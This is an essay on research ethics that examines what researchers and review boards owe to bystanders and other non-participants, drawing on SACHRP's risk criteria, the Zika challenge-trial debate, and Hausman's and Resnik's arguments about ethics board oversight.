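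Research causes long-range harm only when someone uses its findings. Hausman gives the example of research on Arab culture in books such as Raphael Patai's *The Arab Mind* and David Pryce-Jones's *The Closed Circle*. According to Hausman, this research influenced the techniques that American military personnel used to interrogate suspected Arab terrorists. The research could harm prisoners only after military personnel had decided that the books were useful, developed methods from them and used those methods in interrogations.

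Hausman calls the example controversial and doesn't show how much the interrogators relied on the books. That would be hard to show, because interrogators also have orders, training and other sources of ideas, and might have treated the prisoners just as badly without reading the books. The same difficulty arises whenever research is one of several influences on a policy.

Hausman classes this example with genetic findings about families and ethnic groups, since both are outcome-related. But researchers can do much more to prevent harm from the genetic findings. The scientists who studied the Havasupai could have asked the Tribal Council how a paper on inbreeding would affect people, and then changed it or left it unpublished. A scholar of Arab culture could not have consulted prisoners who had not yet been captured. A single work can also do both kinds of harm. A book that generalises about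 "the Arab mind" may lead readers to think worse of their Arab neighbours, whether or not an army uses it.

### Whom SACHRP counts as a non-subject

The advisory committee, SACHRP, uses "non-subjects" for living people who are exposed to research risk, or likely to be, but do not meet the regulatory definition of a human subject. It avoided "bystander" because the word suggests someone physically present, and many of these risks arise at a distance. It also avoided "third party" because that might imply someone less important.

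The definition also covers some people whom researchers do contact. Suppose a man is taking an experimental drug and his partner becomes pregnant. The company running the trial may collect information about her by name to find out whether the baby is healthy. SACHRP still considers her a non-subject if the company wants the information only to check whether the drug harmed her or the baby. Some argue instead that she meets the Common Rule's definition of a human subject, because the company is collecting identifiable information about her as part of a systematic investigation.

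The word "living" excludes people who are not yet born, although SACHRP's own examples include research that alters the human genome and may affect participants' offspring. A child conceived ten years after such a study could inherit the change but was not a living individual when the board reviewed the study.

SACHRP also acknowledges that a better definition of non-subjects would still leave a gap. Research on data that cannot identify anyone, such as a study of anonymous blood samples from one small tribe, would remain outside the rules, even though its published conclusions can hurt a group. SACHRP leaves responsibility for such work with sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors, among others.

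### Four characteristics of a risk

Research could affect almost anyone in some way, so SACHRP needed a means of deciding which risks to non-subjects matter. It describes them by four characteristics:

- Probability is how likely the harm is to occur.
- Magnitude is how extensive, severe or intense it would be.
- Foreseeability is whether researchers could reasonably anticipate it.
- Causal proximity is "the degree to which the harm stems directly and immediately from the research".

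In 2005 the National Research Council and Institute of Medicine proposed a simpler test for third parties, that researchers should focus on risks that are "foreseeable and significant". People assessing risks to participants already consider probability, magnitude and foreseeability. SACHRP adds causal proximity, which describes how closely a harm is connected to the study rather than the harm itself. For example, if a participant passes an infection from the study to a relative, the relative's illness is proximal. If the relative's doctor then tries a drug outside its approved use and the drug causes a rare toxic reaction, that reaction is not proximal.

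SACHRP applies the idea to a study, published in 1997, of aggression in the younger brothers of adolescents with juvenile records. Psychiatrists gave the boys the drug fenfluramine and measured their hormonal response. SACHRP says the study tested the theory that a chemical measurement can predict violence. The boys are participants, but their older brothers and parents may not be, and other families with a child in trouble with the law are not.

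SACHRP says the study could stigmatise the family of any adolescent with a juvenile record. It calls this a direct effect, which the researchers might reduce by designing the study and presenting the results carefully. The results might also lead to policies that put such families under closer surveillance or force them into programmes resembling boot camps. SACHRP considers that possibility speculative and contingent, and therefore outside a board's concern.

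The decision rests almost entirely on causal proximity, because the other characteristics don't separate the two harms as clearly. Being forced into a boot camp is probably worse than being stigmatised, so the excluded harm is greater in magnitude. It is also foreseeable, at least in the sense that SACHRP foresaw it. It may well be less probable, since a legislature would have to act, but SACHRP doesn't estimate the probability of either harm.

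Even the difference in proximity is unclear, because stigma also depends on what other people do. For the youngest brother to be stigmatized, someone such as a teacher has to hear about the research and start treating him as a future criminal. SACHRP treats two similar insurance cases differently. It says that when researchers study a cluster of teenage suicides, a later denial of life insurance to the families would be causally remote. But when researchers find a gene linked to early dementia, its table of examples includes discrimination in life insurance among the potential harms to relatives. In both cases, an insurer has to learn something about a family and decide to act on it.

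A better explanation for the sibling example may be that researchers have some control over stigma. They can leave the neighbourhood unnamed and explain in the paper that most brothers of offenders never become violent, but they have much less control over a legislature. SACHRP hints at this when it says that design and dissemination could reduce the stigma, but it doesn't include control in its definition of causal proximity.

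### A monkey liver and a hospital formula

Some years before 2007, doctors at the University of Wisconsin asked their review board to approve transplanting a monkey's liver into a patient who was dying of liver failure. They expected the patient's body to reject the organ, but hoped it would keep the patient alive until a human liver could be found. The patient had little to lose but, as Hausman tells it, the worry was that the transplant might introduce a new infectious disease into the human population. The board confined itself to the patient's interests only after it was assured that others knew about this wider danger.

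An epidemic was unlikely but could have been enormous. The doctors had no reliable figure for the probability. But suppose the transplant had a one in 100,000 chance of starting an epidemic that would kill a million people. The expected loss would be ten lives, against one patient's chance of survival. Australia's national ethics guidelines, which SACHRP quotes, tell committees reviewing animal-to-human transplants to consider both the potential for catastrophic harm and the extent to which the risks are unknown.

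Foreseeability is harder to settle. SACHRP says that an unlikely risk can still be foreseeable. But it also says that a risk that has never occurred before is not foreseeable, because it "cannot ordinarily be predicted" from, for instance, pre-clinical studies or experience with similar procedures. A new disease from a monkey liver would be unprecedented by definition, yet people in Wisconsin did think of it. They could foresee the type of harm, but not which virus would cause it or how it would spread.

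The epidemic would also be a direct harm, because the operation itself would release the virus, without anyone having to use what the doctors had learned. The clearest case is a nurse who catches the disease from the patient. A long series of infections separates the ten-thousandth victim, in another country, from the operation. SACHRP says that a harm is causally remote when it "depends upon a chain of events". Taken literally, that would make an epidemic more remote the further it spread. It makes more sense to call the whole epidemic direct and conclude that remoteness does not depend on the number of steps.

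The formula for follow-up calls raises the opposite problem. Suppose the hospital's managers have told the researcher that they will adopt it next month, and the researcher's tests confirm that some patients with sparse records will not get calls. A few of them could have complications that go untreated. This harm is very likely and easy to foresee, but it is causally remote by SACHRP's account, because it comes from applying the findings and reaches patients only through the managers' decision.

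At the 2021 workshop, Shah suggested that the legal idea of an "intervening cause" might help with such cases. The term refers to someone who acts between the original actor and the person harmed. The managers fit this description, and their role matters because they can test the formula themselves and are responsible for their own patients. But an intervening choice can't be enough to make a harm remote. A participant in an HIV study who has unprotected sex also makes a choice, and SACHRP counts the resulting danger to the partner among the risks that boards may consider.

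A harm's causal proximity therefore does not determine whether it is foreseeable. The missed calls are foreseeable but remote. A harm can also be direct but impossible to foresee, as when a mother takes a trial drug and her breast-fed baby has a reaction that no earlier study gave reason to expect. That harm is direct because nobody else's decision comes between the drug and the baby.

This matters for SACHRP's defence of the long-range effects clause, which is that long-range effects are speculative and often contingent. A legislature's response to research on young offenders is probably both. The missed calls are contingent because they depend on the managers, but they are hardly speculative when the managers have announced their plans. Anyone who wants to exclude the missed calls has to argue that the managers' responsibility is reason enough, without relying on the difficulty of prediction.

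### Where a trained AI model falls

Harm from a trained AI model is difficult to place among the three kinds. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on a task. The weights are a sort of finding, since they capture patterns in the training data, but they are also a working product.

In most research, a finding needs more work before it becomes a product. If the hospital researcher publishes a paper showing that patients who live alone are more likely to fall ill again, another hospital has to turn the finding into a procedure before it affects any patient. A drug trial does involve a usable product, but a company normally has to get the drug approved and manufacture it before the public can buy it. If the researcher instead trains a model on the ten thousand records and posts it online, another hospital could download it and use it to rank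 its own patients the same afternoon.

Harm to those patients resembles all three kinds in some way. Releasing the model is something the researcher does, like setting bait in a flat. The harm depends on what the model has learned, which makes it similar to outcome-related harm. It also happens only if someone at the second hospital decides to use the model, so it is an effect of applying knowledge.

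The term "long-range" usually implies that time will pass and that other people will do further work and make their own decisions. Releasing a model can remove most of the delay and work while still leaving the decision to someone else. Reviewers who judge remoteness by time and effort will call the resulting harm direct, while those who judge it by who makes the final decision will call it remote.

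## Whether bystanders have a weaker claim to protection than participants

Suppose the sleeping-pill trial exposes a volunteer and a passing motorist to the same small chance of a broken leg. A review board has to consider the risk to the volunteer but not the risk to the motorist, because only the volunteer meets the legal definition of a human subject. That definition is not a moral reason to treat them differently, since the injury would hurt both equally. If the volunteer deserves more protection, it must be because of something about taking part in research. What researchers owe the motorist is also a separate question from who should check that they provide it.

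### Reasons for protecting participants

Researchers use participants, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* takes the field's central problem to be when researchers may expose people to risks of harm for the benefit of others. A common answer starts from Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means to an end, and *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?* bases the consent requirement on this principle. Volunteers who understand a study and agree to it have made its purpose partly their own, whereas a researcher who enrols people without asking treats them like equipment.

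Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, argues that bystanders differ morally from participants because researchers put them at risk without using them. Walen therefore thinks consent is more often unnecessary for bystanders than for participants who face similar risks. One test is whether the study would still work if the person were absent. Researchers who infect volunteers with a virus need those infections to learn anything, but if a volunteer's husband catches the virus at home, his illness adds nothing to the results. On this view, harming people as a means is harder to justify than harming them as a side effect, even if the injuries are identical.

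The husband could reply that he is just as ill and that nobody asked for his consent. His wife heard the risks explained, could refuse, probably received payment and could leave the study, while he had none of these advantages. The difference between using people and endangering them may explain why researchers need her permission more than his, but it does not show that they may expose him to more risk. Consent normally makes a risk easier to justify, so the limit on risk should seemingly be lower for someone who has not consented.

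*Bystanders, risks, and consent* uses the same distinction to argue against a very low limit. It defends a limit that rises with the trial's expected benefits, and holds that exposing someone to a significant risk of serious harm for the sake of others does not always require their consent. *Risky research and bystander consent* (2020) is more cautious and finds "no quick and easy answer" to whether such research violates bystanders' rights.

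The other reasons for protecting participants apply to bystanders at least as well. The conflict of interest that made the National Commission want independent review may be worse for bystanders. A researcher who treats volunteers badly will have trouble recruiting more, but the researcher needs nothing from the motorist. Participants also bear risks for other people's benefit, often with no medical benefit to themselves, as does the motorist.

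Researchers also create a relationship of trust when they invite people, often patients, to rely on their care. Those who accept have a claim on the researchers that strangers lack. But a special duty to some people does not remove the general duty not to injure others. Bus drivers, for example, have special duties to their passengers but must also avoid hitting cyclists.

A common argument for protecting outsiders is that it maintains public trust in science. This argument works only if the public would find out about the harm and react badly, a weakness that Segal and Wendler (2024) identify in a related debate about very high risks to consenting adults, in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*. If it is wrong to infect a neighbour carelessly, it is wrong even when the public never finds out.

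### The case for moral equality

At the 2021 workshop, Kimmelman said he found it hard to see how the three Belmont principles would not extend to bystanders. Respect for persons makes involuntary exposure a concern, beneficence supports some oversight of the risks, and justice requires that the burdens not fall disproportionately on disadvantaged people. According to OHRP, Hausman said that bystanders who have not been informed or given consent arguably have at least as strong a claim as subjects, though he doubted that review boards would protect them well. Nir Eyal, a bioethicist at Rutgers University who chaired the first session, noted that some people might give non-participants even more protection than subjects. He also asked whether researchers could protect non-participants too much, for instance by stopping HIV cure trials too early for the trials to succeed.

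Holly Fernandez Lynch, a professor of medical ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, compared bystanders with participants whom researchers enrol without consent. The Common Rule lets a board waive consent only if the study poses no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life. If the two groups are moral equals, the same limit should apply to the risk bystanders face without consenting. Federal rules do allow greater risks without consent in a few settings, such as emergency research on patients who are unable to consent, but Fernandez Lynch thought these were poor analogies. One likely reason is that an emergency patient may benefit from the experimental treatment.

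The law is more permissive outside research. Negligence law lets drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, provided they drive reasonably. Whether conduct is reasonable depends on the value of the activity, whether there is a safer way to do it and whether other people can protect themselves. Fernandez Lynch said that the choice between this standard and minimal risk depends on whether research risks are special. The talk's conclusion, according to the outline OHRP (2021) published with the programme, was that more than minimal risk to non-consenting third parties is sometimes acceptable.

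Moral equality therefore does not determine how much protection the motorist and the volunteer should get. A regulator could treat them as equals by giving the motorist the volunteer's safeguards, or by letting researchers expose both to any reasonable risk.

### Deliberate infection and the Zika decision

In a human challenge study, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, usually to test a vaccine or learn how a disease develops. Most need fewer than 100 people, whereas vaccine field trials commonly need thousands. Jamrozik and Selgelid (2020), in *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings*, write that more than 40,000 people have taken part since the Second World War and that recent studies have reported no participant deaths. These studies are a good test of what researchers owe to bystanders, because a volunteer who consents to an infection can pass it to someone who has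 not consented.

In 2016 the US Army's Walter Reed research institute and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases received a proposal for a challenge study with Zika, a mosquito-borne virus, and set up an independent committee. The committee's report, *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2017), shows how the risks to participants and bystanders could differ.

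Most adults infected with Zika have no symptoms. The main serious danger to volunteers was Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, at an estimated 1.1 to 2.3 cases per 10,000 infections. The risk to fetuses was much higher, so those most at risk might not be in the study. In a US registry of infected pregnant women, 6 percent of the pregnancies involved birth defects, and a Brazilian study found a 42 percent rate of abnormalities.

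A volunteer could infect a partner through sex, and a pregnant partner could infect her fetus. A mosquito that bit a volunteer could then infect a neighbour. The virus could also spread through blood transfusions and perhaps breast milk, and nobody had explained how it passed between a father and son in Utah.

Keeping volunteers in hospital until they test negative blocks most of these routes, as researchers already do in malaria and dengue studies. But it shifts the burden to the volunteers, who give up their freedom and time at home to protect others. Most challenge studies confine volunteers for no more than ten days. The committee thought Zika might spread through semen for 24 days or longer, and one report had found the virus in semen 93 days after infection. Researchers would therefore have to rely on volunteers to use contraception and be honest about their sex lives after discharge.

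Volunteers might also leave early. The right to withdraw protects participants, but a volunteer who leaves while still infectious endangers everyone at home. Fernandez Lynch said at the workshop that researchers are responsible for anticipating this and planning for it.

The committee found that the known risks to volunteers in a Zika challenge study were comparable to those of early drug trials in healthy people. It set a stricter standard for outsiders, who generally could not know about the risk, protect themselves or consent, requiring researchers to reduce the risk to "near-zero". Researchers could not show that they had met this standard because it was too uncertain how Zika spread and for how long. The committee concluded that such a study could be ethical in principle but should not go ahead at that time. According to OHRP, it also thought the study was not valuable enough to justify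 the risk, because the sponsors developing vaccines did not plan to wait for the results.

In IRB Advisor's *Researcher: Human Infection Trials for Zika Could Be Safely Performed*, Anna Durbin of Johns Hopkins University, who later led the first Zika challenge study, disputed the danger to outsiders. More than 40,000 cases in travellers had led to about 40 sexual transmissions, or roughly one in a thousand. If that rate held for 20 infected volunteers who went straight home, there would be about a one in 50 chance that any of them infected a partner, who would probably not be pregnant. The true rate may be higher, since people without symptoms are less likely to get tested. Durbin conceded that there was little good data on how long people shed live virus, because the usual test detects pieces of virus whether or not they are infectious, and this worried the committee too.

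Durbin and colleagues completed the first study in 2023. Healio's *Researchers infect women with Zika virus to help find a vaccine* (2023) reports that they enrolled 28 women, infected 20 and gave the others a placebo. The infected women stayed in hospital until they were free of the virus, and participants continued to use birth control for two months. The committee had suggested enrolling only women as a way to protect fetuses. A woman can consent to a risk to her own future pregnancy, and researchers can test her for pregnancy, whereas an infected man may endanger a partner the researchers never meet.

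The team then began infecting men to find out how long the virus remains infectious in semen. The men would also stay in hospital until they cleared the virus, so the researchers could collect the missing evidence without exposing the men's partners. In 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Immunization Research's *Dengue Vax/Zika Challenge (CIR 369)* invited volunteers to a Zika challenge that it described as an outpatient study.

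The near-zero standard has not become the general rule. In 2020, several members of the Zika committee helped write recommendations for studies that would deliberately infect volunteers with the COVID-19 virus. Under these recommendations, researchers should minimise risks to third parties, keep them reasonable relative to the study's social value and stay below an upper limit. Fernandez Lynch, who was one of those members, later pointed out that the near-zero standard gives bystanders more protection than participants get when they are enrolled under a waiver of consent.

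Zika may still warrant extra caution. Shah argued at the workshop that unusual risks are worse for third parties because people do not know to take precautions. A couple in Baltimore would not expect to encounter Zika, but a couple in a Brazilian city during an outbreak might already be using insect repellent and delaying a pregnancy. Jamrozik and Selgelid list as an open question whether researchers may impose more third-party risk where a disease is already common. The Zika committee noted that even there, a study could introduce a new strain after an outbreak had faded.

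### Asking each bystander

Researchers can sometimes ask a bystander for consent. In some trials of possible HIV cures, they stop participants' usual drugs to see whether a new treatment controls the virus, and participants may become infectious again. Donn Colby, a research physician, described two cases in which participants infected regular partners, even though the researchers knew the partners and had counselled them. A stricter study could require a partner's consent before enrolling a participant.

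But asking a partner for consent may reveal that the participant has HIV, and a partner who refuses can keep the participant out of the study. Fernandez Lynch called this veto one of the most ethically challenging situations. Researchers also cannot ask casual partners they don't know about, and a fetus cannot consent.

Researchers could not extend the consent requirement to everyone their work affects. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, points out that almost all research affects outsiders, if only by making it harder to park near the clinic. If someone declines to take part, the researchers can enrol someone else, but if every neighbour had the same right to refuse, one refusal could stop the trial.

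Steel also rejects a general right to refuse risks. In Steel's example, a person slightly endangers pedestrians by driving, but would slightly endanger the downstairs neighbour by staying at home, because the floor might collapse. The pedestrians and the neighbour cannot all have a right to refuse, because the person could then neither drive nor stay at home.

This rules out a right to refuse every risk but still allows a right to refuse some. The neighbour who wants a parking space has no veto, but a pregnant woman has a strong claim to know that her husband may bring home Zika, which could damage her fetus. Jonathan Herington, a philosopher at the University of Rochester, suggested at the workshop that people might have a veto over risks that affect bodily autonomy, matters of conscience or equal citizenship. That would cover more than the Zika case, and someone would still have to decide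 how likely a bodily harm must be before the veto applies.

### Asking the community

Steel thinks researchers who cannot ask every individual for consent usually don't need to ask the community as a whole. In a democracy, communities already decide through their laws which risks to allow, so researchers who follow the law of a legitimate state have the community's permission. Public meetings and advisory boards can make a study better or more respectful, but on this view they are not a form of consent.

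Steel also doubts that anyone can say which community should decide. In France, researchers tested a treatment to prevent bacterial sexually transmitted infections in gay men. If the treatment increased antibiotic resistance, it could harm other gay men, but also anyone in France who was sexually active, because sexual networks overlap. The argument for asking gay men as a group therefore applies to everyone else at risk.

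Steel makes an exception for states that do not represent the people affected, such as an authoritarian government in violent conflict with a minority. Steel compares those people to an incapacitated patient with no one to speak for them. A doctor treats an unconscious accident victim without waiting for consent, and researchers might likewise test heat-reflecting roof coatings in a hot, poor region, because hardly anyone wants to suffer from heat. Researchers should be more reluctant if the study involves something the people affected might reasonably reject.

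The argument is weakest where the law sets no specific limits on risk, and Steel acknowledges that US research rules set none for risks to non-participants. Negligence law still applies, but the record of the Common Rule does not show that Congress, the National Commission or HHS ever decided how much risk a volunteer's neighbours should bear. Their silence therefore can't be treated as the neighbours' permission.

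Community consent is more convincing when the community has its own government. The Havasupai Tribal Council, for example, could have refused the later blood studies with an authority that an advisory board at a city clinic lacks. Herington warned that without clear political authority, decisions on a community's behalf lack legitimacy. People who disagree also remain exposed unless the study stops. US rules for emergency research without consent require researchers to consult the community, but Steel notes that researchers do not have to do what it asks.

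### Limits, precautions and compensation

Reviewers can limit the risk to bystanders even if the bystanders haven't consented. They could set a fixed limit, such as minimal risk, or allow more risk when a study is more valuable. It seems reasonable to accept slightly more risk for a vaccine that could prevent thousands of birth defects than for a study of little use. A fixed limit doesn't allow for that difference, but it is harder for researchers to get around. A sliding limit depends on an estimate of the study's value, and researchers tend to rate their own work highly.

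Researchers should also reduce the risk to bystanders as far as they reasonably can, whether or not anyone has consented and even if they do not know who the bystanders are. Doing so may make the study harder for participants, as isolation does, but researchers can explain the burden to participants, pay them for it and let them refuse. They usually cannot do this for bystanders, which is a good reason to shift some of the burden to participants.

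The same reasoning does not justify every precaution. Resnik noted that excluding pregnant women from a trial to protect fetuses also denies the women access to research. Herington similarly noted that cancelling a challenge study may leave people living with the disease at greater risk.

In the University of Washington's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*, Shah praised the precautions in studies of malaria and schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, but said other scientists might not consider the danger to bystanders because there is no accepted "trigger" for doing so.

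Compensation comes too late to prevent harm, as the Tuskegee families show. The researchers misled the men about their illness, so the men had no reason to warn their wives about syphilis. When the government extended its health programme to the families in 1975, it recognised that people outside a study can have a claim against those who ran it. But by then the wives had gone decades without the warning they needed to protect themselves, and medical care could not undo the damage to children born with syphilis.

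The government had plainly wronged the Tuskegee families, but compensation is more contentious when researchers have taken every reasonable precaution, because negligence law allows people to impose reasonable risks without paying for the harm. A duty to compensate bystanders would go further than negligence law. A fair argument for it is that if the public gets the vaccine, a neighbour who catches the virus from a volunteer should not have to bear the loss alone. The Zika committee included a system of compensation for injury among its conditions for challenge studies, and a funder could extend such a system to people the volunteers infect.

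### Risks spread thinly over millions

*Does benefit justify research with children?* compares research without consent to activities such as storing radioactive waste and running a transport system, which also impose risks on people who have not agreed to them. Research can also put people at risk who are not its subjects. Eyal cited nuclear weapons tests that exposed nearly 125,000 residents of French Polynesia to excessive radiation, although none of them were research subjects or had given consent.

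Individual consent is impossible on that scale, and no advisory board could speak for several million people. Community consent is possible mainly in Steel's sense, as law made by a legitimate government, and it carries more weight if the government has considered the particular risk.

A limit on each person's risk works poorly for bystanders because a project can affect so many of them. Suppose a project gives each of 20 million people a one in a million chance of dying. Each person's risk might count as minimal, but the project would be expected to kill 20 people. A study that gives each of 20 volunteers a one in 10,000 chance of dying would be expected to cause 0.002 deaths, although each volunteer faces a hundred times the risk. Reviewers of the larger project would also need a limit on total harm. International guidelines that Shah cited at the workshop already advise researchers to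 consider aggregate risks, including risks to groups and populations.

The duty to take precautions carries over most easily and becomes more demanding as the number of people grows. Halving the risk in the larger project would save ten expected lives, so it justifies far more effort and expense than halving the risk in the smaller one.

Compensation is harder to arrange because it may be impossible to identify the victims. An illness caused by radiation often looks the same as one with another cause. The Tuskegee programme could at least find the men's wives and children. When harm is spread thinly over many people, a government might have to pay for the health care of everyone exposed, or compensate people according to the probability that the exposure made them ill.

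Some effects on outsiders may need no compensation. Kimmelman mentioned studies of donated organs that could change the order in which patients on a waiting list receive transplants. A patient who moves down the list loses something, but may have had no right to the earlier place. Robertson (2020), in *The Ethics of Research That May Disadvantage Others*, argues that research that sets back the interests of non-participants is typically permissible, partly by appealing to status quo bias, the tendency to favour existing arrangements simply because they exist.

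A few people can also lose heavily even when the average person benefits. Herington observed that research risks often fall on people who are already worse off, while the benefits go to those who are well off. If the formula for follow-up calls were applied to ten million patients, the average patient might do slightly better, while most of the missed complications would occur among people who had rarely seen a doctor.

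## Whether research ethics boards should judge risks to non-participants

If researchers owe something to the motorist and the neighbour, someone should check that they provide it. Review boards are the obvious candidates because a board already reads the plan for the sleeping-pill trial before it starts and can demand changes. To decide when a volunteer can safely go home, the board has to find out how long the pill keeps people drowsy, which is also most of what it would need to know to protect other drivers.

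In a 2006 article, David Resnik, a bioethicist at NIEHS, and Richard Sharp proposed that research ethics boards should judge risks to non-participants. Daniel Hausman replied the next year in *Third-Party Risks in Research*. Resnik and Hausman both returned to the question at the 2021 federal workshop, and by then Hausman seemed less sure of his answer.

### Resnik and Sharp's proposal

Resnik and Sharp start from the general duty not to harm other people. According to Hausman, they think this duty requires boards to consider risks to third parties as well as participants. Resnik wrote in a 2008 summary of the argument that researchers and boards should deal with such risks if they can identify and prevent them.

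Researchers' duty not to harm non-participants does not by itself mean that ethics boards should judge those risks. Researchers also have a duty not to falsify data, and universities usually leave that to other officials. The argument for giving boards this role is practical, and much of it comes from Hausman, who made the best case he could for the role before arguing against it. Board members already study a trial closely to protect the volunteers, so they are well placed to notice, before it begins, who else could get hurt.

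Resnik and Sharp suggested that boards ignore risks to third parties whom the research does not directly affect. In OHRP's record of the workshop, most of Resnik's examples are people close to a participant, such as children who might find trial medication that a parent has brought home. But Resnik also listed an employer who lets researchers study the workers' health and might lose business as a result.

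It is doubtful whether a board should count risks to an employer. If a study finds that solvents in a factory are damaging the workers' nerves, the owner may face lawsuits, but counting that against the study would be perverse. Hausman made a similar point at the workshop when another speaker raised the interests of a restaurant that researchers inspect. He said that harming a group is not always bad, and that driving a restaurant out of business might sometimes be a good thing. A board would therefore have to ask whether the third party has any right to avoid the loss, as well as whether the research causes it directly.

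For risks that count, Resnik suggested that a board ask whether they are reasonable given the value of the research, whether they are more than minimal, and whether the research is simply too risky. Resnik meant "reasonable" as a moral judgement that takes everything relevant into account. Members should consider the social benefit of the research, the value of the freedom to do it, who bears the risks, and whether the procedure for imposing them was fair. They should also rely on good evidence rather than gut feeling, and decide similar cases alike.

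Treatment with radioactive iodine shows how this might work. When participants go home afterward, researchers can tell them how to clear the iodine from their bodies faster and how to clean up after themselves, and can make sure they do not travel home by public transport. Resnik wondered whether it was appropriate to give participants so much responsibility. The factors would help a board discuss that question but not settle it, because Resnik did not say how to weigh a participant's inconvenience against a bus passenger's exposure.

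### Who would write the rules

Hausman considered whether judging risks to non-participants is too big a task for boards. Research that lets people with a hereditary disease have children may lead to the birth of children with severe medical problems. Research that saves a sick prisoner's life may lead to crimes after the prisoner's release. If a participant's death would hurt dependants, should boards prefer volunteers without families? Should they prefer poor volunteers to rich ones, because the families of the poor would lose less income? Hausman found these complications disquieting but did not base his argument on them, since any institution that protected third parties would face them too. General rules could resolve most of them, such as a rule to ignore any harm to others that comes from saving a participant's life or improving the participant's health.

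Hausman's objection about policy is that protecting outsiders requires general rules, which are matters of public policy, and boards do not make policy. Boards have no formal way to coordinate their decisions or to tell legislators that a question needs a broader policy. He concludes that the task does not suit them.

But boards don't write the rules that protect participants or fetuses either. HHS wrote those rules, and boards apply them. HHS could also require, for instance, that volunteers infected with a dangerous live virus stay in a clinic until they can no longer pass it on, and boards in different states could apply that rule equally well. So the objection is strongest against telling boards to protect outsiders without telling them how. At the workshop, Hausman predicted that boards would vary in how they handled the task. Daniel Nelson, a former director of the human research office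 at the Environmental Protection Agency, said that boards function well when they have a clear process to follow, but he thought they were unlikely to deal with third-party risks very well without clear guidance.

A rule also cannot settle every decision in advance. If the Wisconsin board had ruled on the risk of an epidemic from the monkey liver, a handful of people in one city would have accepted or refused that risk on behalf of everyone else. In such a case, a general rule could at most require the board to send the question to someone with wider authority.

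### Research that boards never see

Hausman's next objection is that boards review only research on people, while experiments on plants or animals, or in nanotechnology, can also endanger the public. Protecting third parties from all of this research would overwhelm the boards. If they covered only research on people, other bodies would have to handle the rest, and Hausman considers it inefficient to have two systems for similar risks.

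Nelson gave the workshop a good example of the gap. To see how restaurant managers would respond, a professor of organisational behaviour wrote to 200 top restaurants in a major city, falsely telling each that a diner had contracted severe food poisoning there during an anniversary celebration. A chef or waiter could have lost a job over an illness that never happened, yet Nelson listed the study among those that would not ordinarily count as research on human subjects. He said that more than half of his examples fell outside the federal rules, although the count in OHRP's list is seven of sixteen, and that perhaps most of the others would qualify for exemptions.

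*Journalists, district attorneys and researchers* (2015) describes similar risks in two health-services studies with no human subjects. In one, front-office staff at medical practices could have been in trouble if the authorities had identified and fined the practices. In the other, hospital employees who supplied cost data might have faced discipline from their managers. The article argues for involving boards in such work, and notes that British guidelines for market researchers who pose as customers already say that staff must not suffer as a result.

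Boards could probably review a few more studies of this kind, but not every laboratory and field trial. Reviewing only some could still prevent harm to people outside the studies, so limited capacity is a poor reason for boards to protect none of them.

Reviewers can divide the work without duplicating it. Jonathan Herington, a philosopher at Rochester, suggested that boards should deal with risks linked to participants and risks to identifiable third parties, but was less certain that they should be involved in studies without direct participants. A board would then consider the family of a vaccine volunteer, and someone else would consider people living near a virus laboratory. The two groups might get unequal protection, which is a reason to improve protection for the laboratory's neighbors, since reducing it for the volunteer's family would not help them.

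### Whether participants would lose their protector

Hausman also fears that boards would protect participants less well if they had to consider outsiders too. Boards now look after only participants, and precautions for third parties can conflict with participants' interests, as Resnik and Sharp acknowledged.

In studies that deliberately infect volunteers, the interests of participants and outsiders conflict, because isolation protects outsiders at the volunteers' expense. Jamrozik and Selgelid mention an alternative, in which public health officials monitor infections in the area and use genetic tests to check whether the study's strain has spread. This is much easier on participants, but it can detect the strain's spread only after someone outside the clinic has caught it.

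This conflict would remain if a separate committee judged the risks to the neighbours. If that committee cared only about the neighbours, it would have no reason to consider how long the volunteers spent in isolation. A single committee can at least consider both the burdens each precaution imposes and whom it helps.

Still, participants would lose a board that protects only them, and their interests can conflict with those of outsiders. The board could address this by making its decisions in a fixed order. It would first apply every existing safeguard for participants, and only then add precautions for outsiders, which the researchers would have to explain to volunteers before they enrolled. If the precautions made the study too hard on the volunteers, the study would not go ahead. This order would prevent most trade-offs at participants' expense, but it would not settle what a board should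 do about an infectious volunteer who insists on leaving.

It would not give boards more time, either. At the workshop, Hausman added that boards are already heavily burdened. Holly Fernandez Lynch agreed that they face many challenges but thought the issue might be an opportunity to rethink their role.

### Different standards for people who have not consented

Third parties often cannot consent and get nothing in return. Hausman infers from this that they need stricter protections of other kinds, and that the criteria written for participants should not apply to risks to third parties. He predicts that a board responsible for both groups would probably apply the same standards to both.

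The prediction is the weak part of this argument, because boards already work with several standards. They apply extra rules to research on children and prisoners, and they may waive consent only if the research poses no more than minimal risk. Hausman gives no evidence that members confuse these rules with the ordinary ones.

However, the Common Rule contains no separate standard for third parties that a board could apply. If HHS only added the words "or others" wherever the approval criteria mention risks to subjects, a board could find a neighbour's risk of infection reasonable given the importance of the expected knowledge, even though that test was designed for people who had the chance to say no. Hausman is right that this would be a bad rule. A better rule would set a lower maximum risk for people who have not consented, and there is no obvious reason a board could not follow it.

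### Harmful findings and democratic control

Hausman thinks the case against making boards responsible for outcome-related risks is even stronger. A board that judged the effects of findings would have to assess the overall good and harm that science does, and how fairly society distributes them. Boards belong to particular institutions, and their members do not represent all the groups that a finding might help or hurt.

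Hausman also objects on democratic grounds that people whom research puts at risk should have some say in how it is regulated. Experts can help, but decisions about who should bear the harm from otherwise useful knowledge call for public participation, with protections for minorities. Hausman argues that the boards could not meet this requirement even if they were radically rebuilt as committees for evaluating science. Findings also cross borders, and legitimate governments may disagree about which research to permit.

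One reply is that the present arrangement is hardly democratic. When no public body considers the effects of a finding, researchers, funders and journal editors decide what to study and publish, and the people affected did not elect them. Another reply is that elected governments often make rules for unelected officials to apply. A legislature could decide which harms matter and leave boards to look for them in particular studies.

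That reply works better in principle than in practice. To give boards useful instructions about research on welfare or gun control, a legislature would have to say which conclusions are harmful. That would be the censorship social scientists feared from boards, with the force of law. Hausman seems right about research of this kind, and a board should have no veto over it.

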